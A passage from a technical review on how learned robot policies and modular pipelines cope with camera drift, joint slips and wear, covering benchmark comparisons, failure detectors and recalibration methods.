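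Khazatsky and colleagues also tested whether DROID makes policies more robust. They trained policies for six tasks on 50 to 150 demonstrations each, either alone or mixed half and half with a larger dataset. Mixing in DROID gave a success rate 22 percentage points above the next best option in familiar conditions and 17 points above it in altered ones. But the alterations were mostly extra objects on the table or an unfamiliar item to pick up. Only one task, cooking lentils, included a camera shift, and it was combined with extra objects. The gain is good evidence for varied data in general but little evidence about drift.

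### When variety creates a shortcut

Adding viewpoints can even hurt performance if each one is paired with particular tasks, as in the earlier experiment where a robot ignored its instruction and did the task that matched the camera view. Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation. When they raised the number of viewpoints in a dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, a small VLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

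Xing and colleagues suspect that large public collections have this structure. Open X-Embodiment consists of many separate datasets, each recorded in a different laboratory with its own cameras and tasks. When they compared the first images of the recordings, the datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap. Images within each dataset varied far less than those in ordinary image collections, even in DROID. A network trained on such fragments can identify the laboratory from the background and then rely on whatever was constant there, including the camera pose.

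The remedy took fairly little work. On a real robot, the VLA π0 succeeded in 20 percent of attempts at new combinations of viewpoint and instruction. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 percent. When they instead generated artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, it rose to 55 percent.

Their measure of association shows why a shared task helps. Two sets of recordings that each have their own single viewpoint and task score 1, the maximum. If half of each set shows a shared task instead, the viewpoint reveals the task only half of the time. The two factors share 0.5 bits of information, the tasks carry 1.5 bits and the viewpoints 1, so the association is

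2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4

A laboratory that adds new tasks while its camera mount sags should occasionally re-record some of the old tasks.

Other studies agree that some kinds of variety are more useful than others. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (2025) found that skills failed to transfer from a larger dataset when its camera poses had little variety and didn't match those of the target task. Good coverage of object positions was also critical, but minimal variety in surface textures was enough. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) argues that variety in surroundings and objects is crucial, while some other kinds may matter less or even confuse the policy. A very large dataset can therefore still vary mostly in things that don't drift.

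### Why wear is harder to vary than a camera

Wear is harder to vary during data collection than the position of a tripod, which someone can move in a minute and then move back. Gripper pads take months of use to wear down, and no one can partly wear out an arm's gearbox for an afternoon and then restore it. A laboratory could save old parts and fit them during data collection, but the data would cover only the kinds of wear those parts happened to have.

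When the fixed camera moves, the demonstrated motion is still correct, so a program can reuse it by rendering the scene from the camera's new position. Recorded commands are harder to reuse when the arm responds differently, because they then produce a different motion. Fei and colleagues left changes in object position out of their training set for a similar reason: the trajectories they could generate automatically were unreliable.

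In simulation, a program can sometimes compute the commands that compensate for a fault. Cui and colleagues took a known fault that rotates an arm's commands, rotated the demonstrated commands the opposite way, and replayed them on the faulty arm. The replays succeeded 93 to 107 percent as often as on the normal arm, with values above 100 percent due to chance. Developers could use this method to generate training data for faults that rotate commands or make them too strong or too weak.

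A network trained on such data would still learn a compromise, since one picture doesn't show which fault the arm has. Suppose half of the training arms travel 10 percent too far and the other half 10 percent too short. To move a distance d, the right command is about 0.91d for the first kind and 1.11d for the second. The command with the smallest average squared error is the mean, about 1.01d. With that command, the first kind of arm moves 1.11d and the second 0.91d. Those errors are almost the same as if the network had been trained only on accurate arms.

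When a camera moves, the image shows that the view has changed, and the right action stays the same. A policy needs some memory of its last few commands and the motion that followed to benefit from training on varied actuators, and most of the policies in LIBERO-RIG have little or no such memory.

The extra training for OFT-Plus varied images and wording but not the arm's response, and the pilot didn't vary the arm's response either. Neither improved on latent faults, which shows that tolerance of camera changes doesn't carry over to changes in the arm. These results don't show that a policy with memory would also fail if it were trained on arms that respond differently.

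### Pretraining on many real robots

Defenders of learned policies can object that most of this evidence comes from small fine-tunes in simulation. A company that trains on thousands of hours from a fleet would have data from arms of different ages, cameras mounted by different people and pads with different amounts of wear. That variety, which replayed LIBERO demonstrations can't match, might make a policy tolerant of drift.

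Training on a large dataset doesn't guarantee protection against drift. The original OpenVLA learned from more than 970,000 real robot trajectories before its final training on LIBERO, yet Fei and colleagues found that changing the camera cut its success rate from 76.5 to 1.1 percent. OpenVLA had only one camera, and its data came from Open X-Embodiment, which Xing and colleagues describe as fragmented. Its final training also used a single fixed view, which may have removed any tolerance it had for camera changes.

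Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026) got much better results with a newer model in *TBD-VLA*. They pretrained a VLA on 160,268 real demonstrations, a third of them from DROID, and then fine-tuned it on LIBERO data with no altered scenes. It succeeded in 83.0 percent of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, about 15 points above the next best model they compared. LIBERO-Plus includes changed camera viewpoints among its alterations, so the result suggests that the benefit of broad real data can persist after fine-tuning on unaltered scenes. The model's design also differs from the others', which may account for part of its lead.

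That tolerance had limits on a real robot. Lee and colleagues report that a changed camera viewpoint could make the model fail completely at pouring liquid from one container to another. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested the pretrained model on other faults, at three levels of severity. From the mildest to the harshest, its success rate fell from 66.5 to 49.5 percent with a shifted camera and from 65 to 42.5 percent with delayed commands. With noise in the hand-position readings, it fell from 65 to 32.5 percent, although such noise hardly affected most of the policies in LIBERO-RIG. Broad pretraining evidently doesn't stop a policy from depending on readings from the arm.

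Results from two Physical Intelligence models are more hopeful. Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 as a policy whose developers chose carefully which factors to vary in its data and which to hold fixed. In tests by Cui and colleagues, π0.5 kept 81 percent of its nominal success with a shifted base, while its predecessor, π0, kept 67 percent. With rotated commands, a latent fault, π0.5 kept 78 percent and π0 kept 71 percent. π0.5 did no better than π0 with a displaced wrist camera. Because the two models differ in more than their data, these results are only a hint that broader training can help with faults that don't show up in images. OFT-Plus, which had much smaller, targeted training, matched π0.5 when the fixed camera twisted (both scored 0.867) and did better when it moved.

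None of these studies isolates drift. Isolating it would require pretraining the same network twice, once on robots that differ in age and wear and once on robots kept close to identical, and then testing both versions on an arm whose joints, pads and mounts have shifted by measured amounts.

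## What direct comparisons of pipelines and learned policies show

The large benchmarks that moved cameras and robot bases included no pipelines, but a few groups have tested pipelines and learned policies on the same tasks. The pipeline did better in the main recent comparison, although the learned policy did better in the 2016 grasping study. None of these studies let a calibration become outdated.

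### Twenty-eight scenes on the same robots

Shen and colleagues compared their pipeline, TiPToP, with π0.5-DROID, a version of the VLA π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of DROID demonstrations. Both systems controlled the same kind of arm and gripper and started from the same arrangements with the same instructions. Of the 28 tabletop scenes, 5 were run in simulation, 8 on the developers' robot and 15 on a robot run by an outside team. TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 55.

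| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Other objects in the way or nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instructions that need interpreting | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The pipeline's whole lead comes from the harder tasks. When told to sort blocks by colour, for example, TiPToP succeeded five times out of five and π0.5-DROID never succeeded. TiPToP uses a vision-language model to work out the goal and a planner to order the steps. Those abilities are unrelated to whether the system has the correct position for its camera.

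The simple tasks come closest to a test of geometry, and on them the learned policy, π0.5-DROID, did slightly better than TiPToP. Its lead comes from one scene, in which the task was to put a banana in a bin. TiPToP failed all ten attempts, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in nine. TiPToP normally represents each object by its convex hull, the tightest shape around it that has no dents, which fills in the curve of a banana. Without that scene, TiPToP leads by 22 successes to 18, in 30 attempts each.

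TiPToP's lead over π0.5-DROID also varied with who ran the test. On the developers' robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 9. In the outside team's tests, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 27. The outside team's figures are probably a better guide to what another laboratory would find, but the two teams used different scenes, so the difference doesn't show that the developers favoured their own system.

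TiPToP observes the scene only once, through its wrist camera, and then moves in open loop, so it continues with an empty gripper if a grasp slips. π0.5-DROID keeps observing and can try again, which probably explains why it moved the red cubes to a plate in five out of five attempts and TiPToP in only one. In *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of household tasks, π0.5 switched between grasping and letting go an average of 2.65 times before it picked up an object.

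Retrying helps most when misses are random. When the rig is off by the same amount every time, the next attempt tends to miss in the same way, as it did in the earlier experiments with biased joints. The learned policy may therefore lose some of its advantage in recovering from slips under drift.

### What a single look depends on

In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues attributed 31 of TiPToP's 55 failures to grasping, 13 to errors in reconstructing object shapes, 6 to the vision-language model and 5 to the planner. Failures caused by stale calibration would mostly be counted under grasping, so bad extrinsics could explain failures in at most roughly 18 percent of the trials. The true share was probably much smaller, because the grasp network sometimes gave high scores to poor grasps, and the system used a cruder method for objects that had no predicted grasp.

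These figures describe a well-calibrated pipeline and don't show how long the calibration lasts. *End-to-end system accuracy test*, a guide from the camera manufacturer Basler, warns that when a hand-eye calibration degrades, the gripper misses by an offset that varies across the workspace. If an operator compensates for the offset in one place, the gripper can still miss objects elsewhere.

How far TiPToP misses depends on the camera's distance from the objects when it takes its one picture. At 0.5 m, a 2-degree turn of the camera in its mount makes the objects appear about 17 mm from where they are. The controller keeps the hand within 5 mm of its planned path, which is less than a third of that error. Shen and colleagues wrote the controller because existing open-source ones, including DROID's default, couldn't follow the timed paths closely enough.

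Wear can also reduce the tracking accuracy itself. The controller pushes each joint with a torque proportional to the gap between its commanded and measured angles, and adds torques calculated from a model of the arm. It has no integral term, so if a worn joint has extra friction τ that the model leaves out, the joint can stop short by as much as

τ / K,

where K is the joint's stiffness setting. Suppose that K is 600 newton-metres per radian and the extra friction is 3 newton-metres. The joint could then stop 0.005 radians short, which moves a hand 0.6 m away by 3 mm. That is small beside the camera error, but it uses up much of a 5 mm allowance.

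A shift in a joint's zero position can be less harmful, because TiPToP's camera is mounted on the arm. If the zero of the base joint, which turns the whole arm, is off by 1 degree, TiPToP miscalculates the camera's direction when it photographs a mug and estimates that the mug is 1 degree to one side of its true position. When the arm moves to the estimated position, the same joint error turns it 1 degree the other way, so the hand reaches the mug. For a joint farther along the arm, the errors cancel completely only if every joint between it and the base is at the same angle during the grasp as it was during the photograph.

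A shifted base should also do little harm. TiPToP measures the scene with a camera on its arm before each plan, so the table doesn't need to stay in the same place relative to the base, provided the objects are still in view and within reach. A pipeline that uses a camera on a tripod would have neither advantage unless someone recalibrated the camera. How well a pipeline tolerates drift therefore depends partly on where its camera is mounted.

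### A camera that the pipeline never used

MolmoSpaces seems to offer a direct test of camera changes. Two of its picking tasks use the same object collection and rendering software but different external camera positions. One task keeps the camera close to the usual over-the-shoulder position for DROID robots, while the other places it randomly near the workspace, where the relevant objects are visible.

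Shen and colleagues report results for 1,000 attempts per task. An attempt counts as a success if the robot lifts the object at any point before time runs out. Cosmos3-Nano and Psi-R2 are models that predict video together with robot actions. All the other systems except TiPToP are VLAs.

| System | Camera near its usual place | Camera placed at random | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiPToP | 48.5% | 47.8% | −0.7 |
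| WALL-OSS-0.5 | 47.2% | 30.1% | −17.1 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 32.2% | 25.7% | −6.5 |
| Psi-R2 | 25.8% | 27.2% | +1.4 |
| MolmoAct2-DROID | 21.9% | 11.1% | −10.8 |
| π0.5-DROID | 7.0% | 8.0% | +1.0 |
| MolmoBot | 64.0% | 63.7% | −0.3 |

TiPToP, a modular pipeline, kept a steady score when a camera was moved, while the success rate of WALL-OSS-0.5, a learned policy with almost the same starting score, fell by more than a third. This doesn't show that explicit calibration protected the pipeline, because TiPToP uses only the wrist camera and the test moved a different one. The simulator also supplied the wrist camera's exact pose and exact depth measurements, so TiPToP's result is not evidence about how a pipeline copes with a stale calibration.

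MolmoBot's steady score is much better evidence, because MolmoBot does use the external camera. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations (*MolmoB0T*, 2026). For each one, a program placed the external camera at a new position anywhere around the workspace, at a distance of 0.2 to 0.8 m. A camera that slips by a few degrees would stay well within that range. The developers didn't have to measure the camera's pose and give it to the policy.

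MolmoBot was trained on data from the benchmark's own simulator, which probably helps to explain its high scores. This is a weaker explanation for why its score didn't drop when the camera moved, because the test used new houses and objects and different rendering software. Two other policies trained on the same data didn't drop either. One, with the design of the older VLA π0, rose from 33.3 to 39.8 percent, and the other, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the data, rose from 25.8 to 29.7 percent. These results strongly support the view that varied training data can make a policy tolerant of external camera movement.

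The program also varied the wrist camera's position by up to 2 cm and its angle by up to 8 degrees, depending on the direction. That is about the right range for simulating a loosening mount, and the extra training for OFT-Plus didn't include this variation. The benchmark comparison doesn't test the effect of the camera variation separately. Tolerance of camera movement also doesn't protect MolmoBot from a slipped joint zero, because MolmoBot commands absolute joint angles, the format that did so badly in the earlier experiments with joint offsets.

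π0.5-DROID's small change means less, because a policy that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts has little to lose. It may also rely mainly on its other camera. When Kim and colleagues blocked the wrist camera in simulation, π0.5's success rate fell to 2 percent, compared with 20 percent when they blocked the external one.

On real robots, π0.5-DROID seemed more sensitive than MolmoBot to the external camera's view. *MolmoB0T* reports that π0.5-DROID succeeded in 63.3 percent of attempts in a kitchen with the usual shoulder view, but averaged 39.2 percent across four rooms with different views. MolmoBot succeeded in 70.0 percent of attempts in the kitchen and averaged 79.2 percent across the four rooms. The rooms also had different objects and surfaces, including a bed in place of a table, so the camera position can't explain the whole difference.

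Overall rankings on the benchmark can also change quickly. In May, Kumar (2026) announced in *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* that the TiPToP pipeline averaged 46.1 percent, nearly double the next-best method that hadn't trained on MolmoBot's data. WALL-OSS-0.5, a newer learned policy, averages 41.3 percent in the later paper by Shen and colleagues. This closed most of the gap, so an overall lead at any one time is weak evidence for either architecture.

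### Finding a couch in six homes

Pipelines had a much larger lead in an older comparison, *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested three systems on the same 60 searches, in which a wheeled robot had to find a named kind of object, such as a couch or a toilet, in one of six homes that were new to it.

The classical system built a map from depth images and headed for the nearest unexplored area until it detected the object. The modular learned system kept the mapping and path planning, but a trained network chose where to explore. The end-to-end system used a network to convert images and other sensor readings directly into commands to move forward, turn or stop. The classical system succeeded in 80 percent of searches, the modular learned system in 90 percent and the end-to-end system in 23 percent.

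Gervet and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between simulated and real images. Both the end-to-end network and the modular system's exploration network were trained in simulation. The end-to-end network took camera images as input, while the exploration network took a floor map with labelled objects, which looks much the same in a simulated home and a real one. To show how much the images differed, they tested a network that outlines objects and had been trained on simulated images. Its accuracy score fell from 0.45 on simulated images to 0.10 on real ones.

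Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77 percent in simulation to 23 percent in real homes, but those figures come from different versions of the system. The version that scored 77 percent failed all ten attempts in a real test home, so they used another version for the six-home test. That version had scored 48 percent in simulation, so its success rate still fell by about half, to 23 percent.

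This is good evidence that a well-chosen interface can protect a system from a change in how the world looks, but weaker evidence about drift in the rig. The mapping step takes the camera's settings as numerical inputs, so the modular system could move to a camera with different settings without retraining. But the study supplied the correct settings and didn't test incorrect ones. Depth-camera errors, such as those caused by mirrors, still accounted for five of the modular system's six failures.

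The result is also out of date as evidence about end-to-end learning. Gervet and colleagues considered it an open problem whether training on randomised images could work for whole houses. MolmoBot was trained entirely in varied simulated houses and had a 79.2 percent success rate on real pick-and-place tasks, about twice that of π0.5-DROID. Picking up objects is a different task from searching a home, but an end-to-end policy trained in simulation can now work on real images.

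In research on self-driving cars, "drift" often means the error that accumulates during a drive when the car doesn't follow its planned path exactly. Tests of how planners recover from that error are useful, but they don't cover slow changes such as an ageing sensor mount or stale calibration.

### One growing fault for both designs

A fair test of slow drift would apply the same growing fault to a pipeline and a learned policy, and measure each with and without recalibration. Existing records of robot trials are a poor substitute. RoboArena, a project in which different laboratories test policies on DROID robots, has released videos and joint movements but not the camera calibration for each session. *OSCAR* (2026) therefore estimated the camera poses from the images, and kept 65 sessions after people inspected the results.

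The choice of fault could determine the outcome of the experiment. The table shows the expected results, based on the evidence so far, for a pipeline like TiPToP and for a policy that uses both a wrist camera and an external camera.

| Fault | Pipeline that looks once through a wrist camera | Policy with wrist and external cameras |
|---|---|---|
| External camera moves | No effect | From almost no loss to more than a third of its success, depending on the policy |
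| Robot base shifts slightly | Little effect while objects stay in view and reach | Some loss for most policies |
| Wrist camera turns in its mount | About 17 mm of error for 2 degrees at 0.5 m | Little loss for π0.5 at 4 degrees, but a large loss at 8 |
| Base joint's zero slips | Errors cancel between photograph and grasp | Large loss likely with absolute joint commands |

The best first test is to turn the wrist camera, because both designs depend on that camera. A mount with a fine adjustment screw could turn it from 0 to 8 degrees in 2-degree steps over several weeks. The tasks should use single objects and plain instructions, so that skill at interpreting language doesn't affect the result. The objects should be spread across the workspace, because an outdated calibration can cause different errors in different places. Some objects should be wide enough to leave only about a centimetre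 of clearance between the gripper's fingers.

The comparison needs two versions of each design. To test the effect of feedback, one pipeline would take a single picture, as TiPToP does now, and the other would take a second just before grasping. From 150 mm away, a 2-degree camera rotation shifts the object's estimated position by only about 5 mm, so the second picture should help even with the wrong extrinsics. To test the effect of varied data, one learned policy would train with a single wrist-camera mount and the other with many, with the same network design and amount of data for both.

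In the first half of the experiment, nobody would correct anything, and each system's success rate at each angle would be reported as a share of its nominal success rate. In the second half, each system would receive the same amount of a technician's time after every step. For the pipelines, the technician would rerun the hand-eye calibration. For the policies, the technician could collect new demonstrations, or measure the camera's new pose and transform its images to match the old one. The rest of the rig would need regular checks so that a second fault didn't develop unnoticed.

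Five attempts per scene, as in most of the TiPToP comparison, would be too few to measure the decline for each scene. Reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent success takes about 80 attempts at each angle, and detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290. Testing four systems at five angles, with and without recalibration, would take 3,200 attempts at 80 per condition. At a minute per attempt, that is about 53 hours of robot time, not much more than the 45 hours that Gervet and colleagues spent in the six homes.

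If the policy trained with many mounts kept its success rate without maintenance while the uncorrected pipelines failed, that would be strong evidence in favor of learned policies for this fault. If its success rate collapsed at an angle where a short recalibration restored the pipelines, the pipelines would have the advantage wherever a technician is available. The experiment would then need repeating with a latent fault, such as a slipped zero in a joint near the wrist.

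## Noticing drift and correcting it

A technician who knows that a camera has turned can quickly recalibrate a pipeline. Noticing the turn may take longer than fixing it, so how much harm drift causes depends on what the robot's owner measures between failures. The owner can measure different things in a pipeline than in an end-to-end policy.

### Predicting where the gripper should appear

A pipeline's stored numbers make predictions that a program can test against a photograph. Suppose a fixed camera watches the arm and the gripper carries a printed marker. The program reads the joint angles and works out the marker's position p in the robot's coordinates. It then uses the extrinsics and the properties of the lens to calculate the pixel where the marker should appear:

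û = π(T · p)

Here T converts positions from the robot's coordinates to the camera's, and π projects them through the lens onto the image. If the program finds the marker at pixel u, the difference u − û is the calibration residual.

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 2-degree turn of the camera shifts a marker near the middle of the image by 600 × tan 2°, or about 21 pixels. A 0.1-degree turn shifts it by about 1 pixel, which is detectable if the software locates markers to within half a pixel. That turn misplaces a mug 0.6 m away by only 1 mm. The check can therefore reveal a sagging mount long before the tilt reaches 1.2 degrees, the angle at which the gripper began to hit the 60 mm object in the earlier example.

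Even a fresh calibration leaves some residual, because the stored link lengths and lens properties are slightly wrong. The owner should record that residual on the day of calibration and base the alarm on the increase from that value. If single measurements vary by half a pixel, the average over 20 arm poses varies by about 0.11 pixels, so an alarm set at an increase of 0.5 pixels would almost never sound by chance.

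To correct the calibration, the program looks for the six extrinsic parameters that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible:

Σ ‖uᵢ − π(T · pᵢ)‖²

The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would shift every predicted pixel, solves for the combination of changes that best cancels the residuals, and repeats until the residuals stop shrinking. Each marker position supplies two equations, so solving for six unknowns takes at least three positions, and in practice many more. The program should then test the new values on arm poses that it left out of the fit.

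The fit can attribute an error to the wrong part. If the zero of the base joint slips by 1 degree, the camera sees the whole arm 1 degree away from where the joint angles put it, exactly as if the camera had moved around the base. The program would wrongly change the extrinsics, but the gripper would still reach objects that the camera sees because the two errors cancel. A slipped elbow causes an error that varies with the arm's pose, so no camera position cancels it and the residuals stay large after the fit. The technician then knows to recalibrate the joints. A marker knocked out of place is more dangerous, because the program may replace a good calibration with a bad one.

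### Checks that cars and cameras run on themselves

Carmakers can't ask drivers to park in front of a printed target every month to recalibrate their sensors. Hu, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Vehicle-to-Sensor Calibration Framework*, note that a sensor's pose may shift during a vehicle's life, and estimate its rotation relative to the car while the car drives. They rely on the fact that a car's wheels keep it from sliding sideways, so on a straight road the car moves along its forward axis. If the camera's images show the car moving 2 degrees to the right of where the camera points, the camera points 2 degrees to the left of that axis.

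NVIDIA describes a similar routine in its developer documentation. The software tracks features between pairs of images and finds the camera motion that best explains how they moved. Comparing the direction of that motion with the car's own gives the camera's pitch and yaw. Estimating roll requires the car to turn, because rolling the camera about the direction of travel leaves that direction unchanged. The software also selects suitable image pairs, so a car that only drives straight could go a long time without a check on roll.

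Some depth cameras can check their own calibration too. Luxonis' *DynamicCalibration* recalibrates a camera from ordinary scenes, typically in seconds, after shocks or long-term drift. It can also check the calibration without overwriting the stored values. Recalibrating restores the depth map, which depends on how the camera's lenses are positioned relative to each other. The check doesn't involve the arm, so a camera could pass it even if its mount has sagged.

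An explicit parameter may still go unchecked. Mapbox's *Dynamic camera calibration* describes in-car camera software that estimates the camera's pitch and roll from the point where parallel road lines appear to meet. The software doesn't estimate yaw, which defaults to 0 degrees, or camera height, which defaults to 1.3 m unless the app supplies a value. Estimated distances along a flat road scale with the assumed height, so if the camera is actually at 1.5 m, a point 30 m ahead appears to be 26 m away. A yaw error of 2 degrees shifts the same point about a metre to one side. The documentation lists both defaults, but the software gives no warning when they are wrong.

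### Comparing today's picture with an old one

An end-to-end policy has no stored camera extrinsics from which to predict a marker's position, but its owner can still check for drift by comparing photographs. Before recording demonstrations, the owner clears the table, moves the arm to a fixed set of joint angles and takes a picture with every camera. The owner then repeats this each week and compares the new pictures with the originals. This reveals any observable fault, because such a fault by definition changes at least one of the pictures.

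The same routine can reveal some latent faults. If a joint's zero has slipped, the arm will be in a different place at the same joint reading, which a fixed camera can detect. To test for overshoot, the owner commands a 100 mm move and photographs the result. Detecting worn pads requires a close-up or a pull test.

The pipeline's advantage in noticing drift is therefore smaller than the "baked in" argument implies. Its residual check detects drift and also gives a corrected parameter, whereas the photographs show only that something has moved. That may be enough for a turned camera, because a person can turn it back until the pictures match. Someone has to schedule both checks.

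### Undoing a known fault outside the network

Correcting a learned policy doesn't always require changing its weights. In the replay test described earlier, Cui and colleagues cancelled a simulated hand-eye error, which turned every command a through an angle v about the vertical, by applying the opposite rotation in advance:

R(v) · R(−v) · a = a

The arm moved as the human demonstrator had intended. With rotations of 10 and 25 degrees, the replays succeeded 93 to 107 percent as often as on the normal arm. By contrast, the policies' pooled success at 25 degrees without correction was 0.279. Each replay figure comes from 20 replays per task suite, so one replay changes it by about 5 percentage points, and a small loss could go unnoticed.

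These were recorded demonstrations, but the same algebra applies to a policy's commands. A few lines of code between the network and the controller would cancel the rotation, and the arm would respond as it did in training. If commands come out too strong or too weak, the code can divide them by the factor by which the arm over- or under-responds. In that test, with errors of 50 percent, the replays succeeded 94 to 100 percent as often as normal. If the arm executes only half of each command, though, the code must double it, which is impossible when the command already exceeds half the controller's maximum.

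The angle was known in the replay, but a robot's owner would have to measure it. One way is to command straight moves and compare them with the motion in the camera's images. If the moves are 50 mm long and the camera locates the hand to within 1 mm at each end, a single move gives the angle to within about 1.6 degrees, and 25 moves give it to within about a third of a degree.

Cui and colleagues left delayed commands out of the benchmark's score because the problem can be fixed outside the network. In a pilot, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 percent to 1 percent. Software that waits for the arm to settle before requesting new commands fixes the problem. The simulated objects stay still while the robot waits, but objects on a conveyor belt would keep moving.

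### Alarms that predict a failed attempt

Most recent work on monitoring VLAs tries to detect that an attempt is going wrong, without asking whether the rig has changed. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, build on a 2025 detector called SAFE. At each step t, a small network reads the policy's internal activations and outputs a risk score r_t. The alarm sounds when

r_t > μ_t + q_α

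where μ_t is the threshold's baseline at that step and q_α is a safety margin, both set from successful calibration runs. The user chooses α, the share of successful runs that may trigger a false alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) also sets its threshold from successful runs that it kept out of training.

According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), the limit on false alarms holds only if new runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. Drift undermines that condition. A turned camera could produce unusual activations in attempts that would have succeeded, and a latent fault could leave the activations normal until the gripper misses.

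Rajaprakash and colleagues tested failure detectors on a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects, clutter, changed lighting and new starting positions. They scored each detector by F1, which balances the share of failures it catches against the share of its alarms that are correct. With the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, and adding altered scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54. An alarm that always sounds would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75, SAFE with the added data scored 0.81, and the constant alarm scored 0.77.

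The constant alarm scores well here because failures were common. If a share p of attempts fail, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), so a score of 0.73 implies that about 58 percent failed. On a robot that fails 5 percent of the time, the same alarm would score about 0.10. The π0 result is still poor for a detector meant to work under changed conditions.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set targets for both false alarms and the share of failures caught before they happen. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it learned the signs of an approaching failure. Both targets held in every run that the method had certified, compared with 57 to 71 percent of runs for earlier detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held less often,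 in 40 to 86 percent of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21 percent for the earlier detectors.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, a bad placement or a lack of progress. These types describe what went wrong in the task, so an engineer would still have to find the cause. For example, a camera that has turned would most likely show up as bad grasps.

Such detectors are also slow to reveal drift. Suppose a robot fails 5 percent of the time, and its detector catches 90 percent of failures and gives false alarms on 10 percent of successes. In 1,000 attempts, it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If drift doubles the failure rate to 10 percent, the alarm rate rises only from 14 to 18 percent, and an owner would need about 500 attempts to have a good chance of noticing. Counting failures directly would take about 150 attempts. A calibration residual or a reference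 photograph can reveal the same fault before it causes a failure.

An alarm is also useful only if it leads to a good response. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger, and compares interventions by how much effort it takes to complete the task from the same point. Under drift, retrying may repeat the same miss. Stopping to run a calibration check takes more effort at first but could fix every later attempt.

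### Adapting from recent motion

A policy with some memory could correct for drift as it works. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a 2021 method for walking robots, is an early example. It first trains a walking policy in simulation with access to facts such as the robot's load, the ground's friction and the strength of the motors. It then trains a second network to infer a compressed version of those facts from the last half second of commands and motion. The real robot has no direct access to those facts, so the policy uses the second network's estimate.

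OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, had no separate estimator. Its policy had memory and was trained in simulations with widely varying physics. When the researchers disabled a simulated joint partway through a run, the policy slowed down, then sped up again as it adjusted. Both systems learned from a wide range of physical conditions, which the camera-focused training of many VLAs leaves out.

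The information needed to correct overshoot accumulates quickly. If the arm receives commands cᵢ and moves by mᵢ, the best estimate of its response is

γ = Σ cᵢmᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

With 10 mm commands and 1 mm of measurement noise, ten commands are enough to estimate γ to within about 3 percent, which would reveal a 10 percent overshoot. The same joint readings can't reveal a slipped zero, because the slip doesn't change the measured size of each move. To detect it, the policy would also have to remember what it saw. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with biased joints, allowing up to six attempts per run rarely helped. A policy that remembered missing to the left could have aimed farther right on the next attempt.

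Some current work uses memory to decide when to intervene. VLA-TuG reads the whole sequence of activations so far, and Podolinsky and colleagues use its alarms to trigger steering, which temporarily changes the VLA's activations to adjust its behaviour. They report that this can raise success on real robots. Steering responds to a predicted failure without estimating what has changed in the rig, so the same fault may trigger it again on the next attempt.

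### Retraining without losing other tasks

When no simple correction exists, the operator can retrain the policy on new data from the changed robot. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used real robot arms to study the side effects of retraining. They trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations per task. They scored performance from 0 to 100, with partial credit for each stage of a task.

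Separate policies, each trained on one task, had an average score of 86.9. A single policy trained on the tasks one after another averaged 31.4 at the end, and its score for hanging a cup on a rack had fallen to 0. Experience replay, which drew about a fifth of the training batches from stored demonstrations of earlier tasks, raised the average to 97.2. The store held only about 100 demonstrations in total, and about ten were enough to prevent an average decline on earlier tasks. Each new task took 5,000 training steps on eight data-centre GPUs.

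The hardware stayed the same throughout, so the study covers learning new skills, not adapting to drift. Under drift, replay can reinforce outdated behavior because the stored demonstrations were recorded before the hardware changed. Suppose a joint's zero has slipped and the operator records new demonstrations for one task out of ten. For the other nine, replay keeps teaching the commands that suited the arm before the slip. Correcting those nine might take 50 new demonstrations per task, or seven and a half hours of recording at one minute per demonstration. A technician who identified the slipped joint could instead change one number in the controller, without retraining the network.

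Replay makes more sense for changes that come and go. If an operator retrains a policy on worn gripper pads and it no longer works with new ones, it will need retraining again when the pads are eventually replaced. Training on stored demonstrations from both conditions could prevent that, provided the policy can distinguish worn pads from new ones in its images.

Learned policies also include stored numbers that can be wrong. Training software rescales commands according to the range in the data, and the robot reverses the scaling when it runs the policy. If an operator retrains on new data and the software increases the range from 40 mm to 44 mm, the same network output moves the arm 10 percent farther. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's range for all later training and testing.

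### Giving the policy its camera's position

A mixed design keeps the end-to-end network but also gives it the camera's extrinsics (its position and orientation) as input. Jiang and colleagues attach six values to each pixel: the direction d of its line of sight and the product p × d, where p is a point on that line. These values change when the extrinsics change, even if the picture looks the same. On a real arm, this improved two kinds of policy in all three tasks, with 21 attempts per setting. In simulation, policies without this input needed several times as many training cameras to match those with it.

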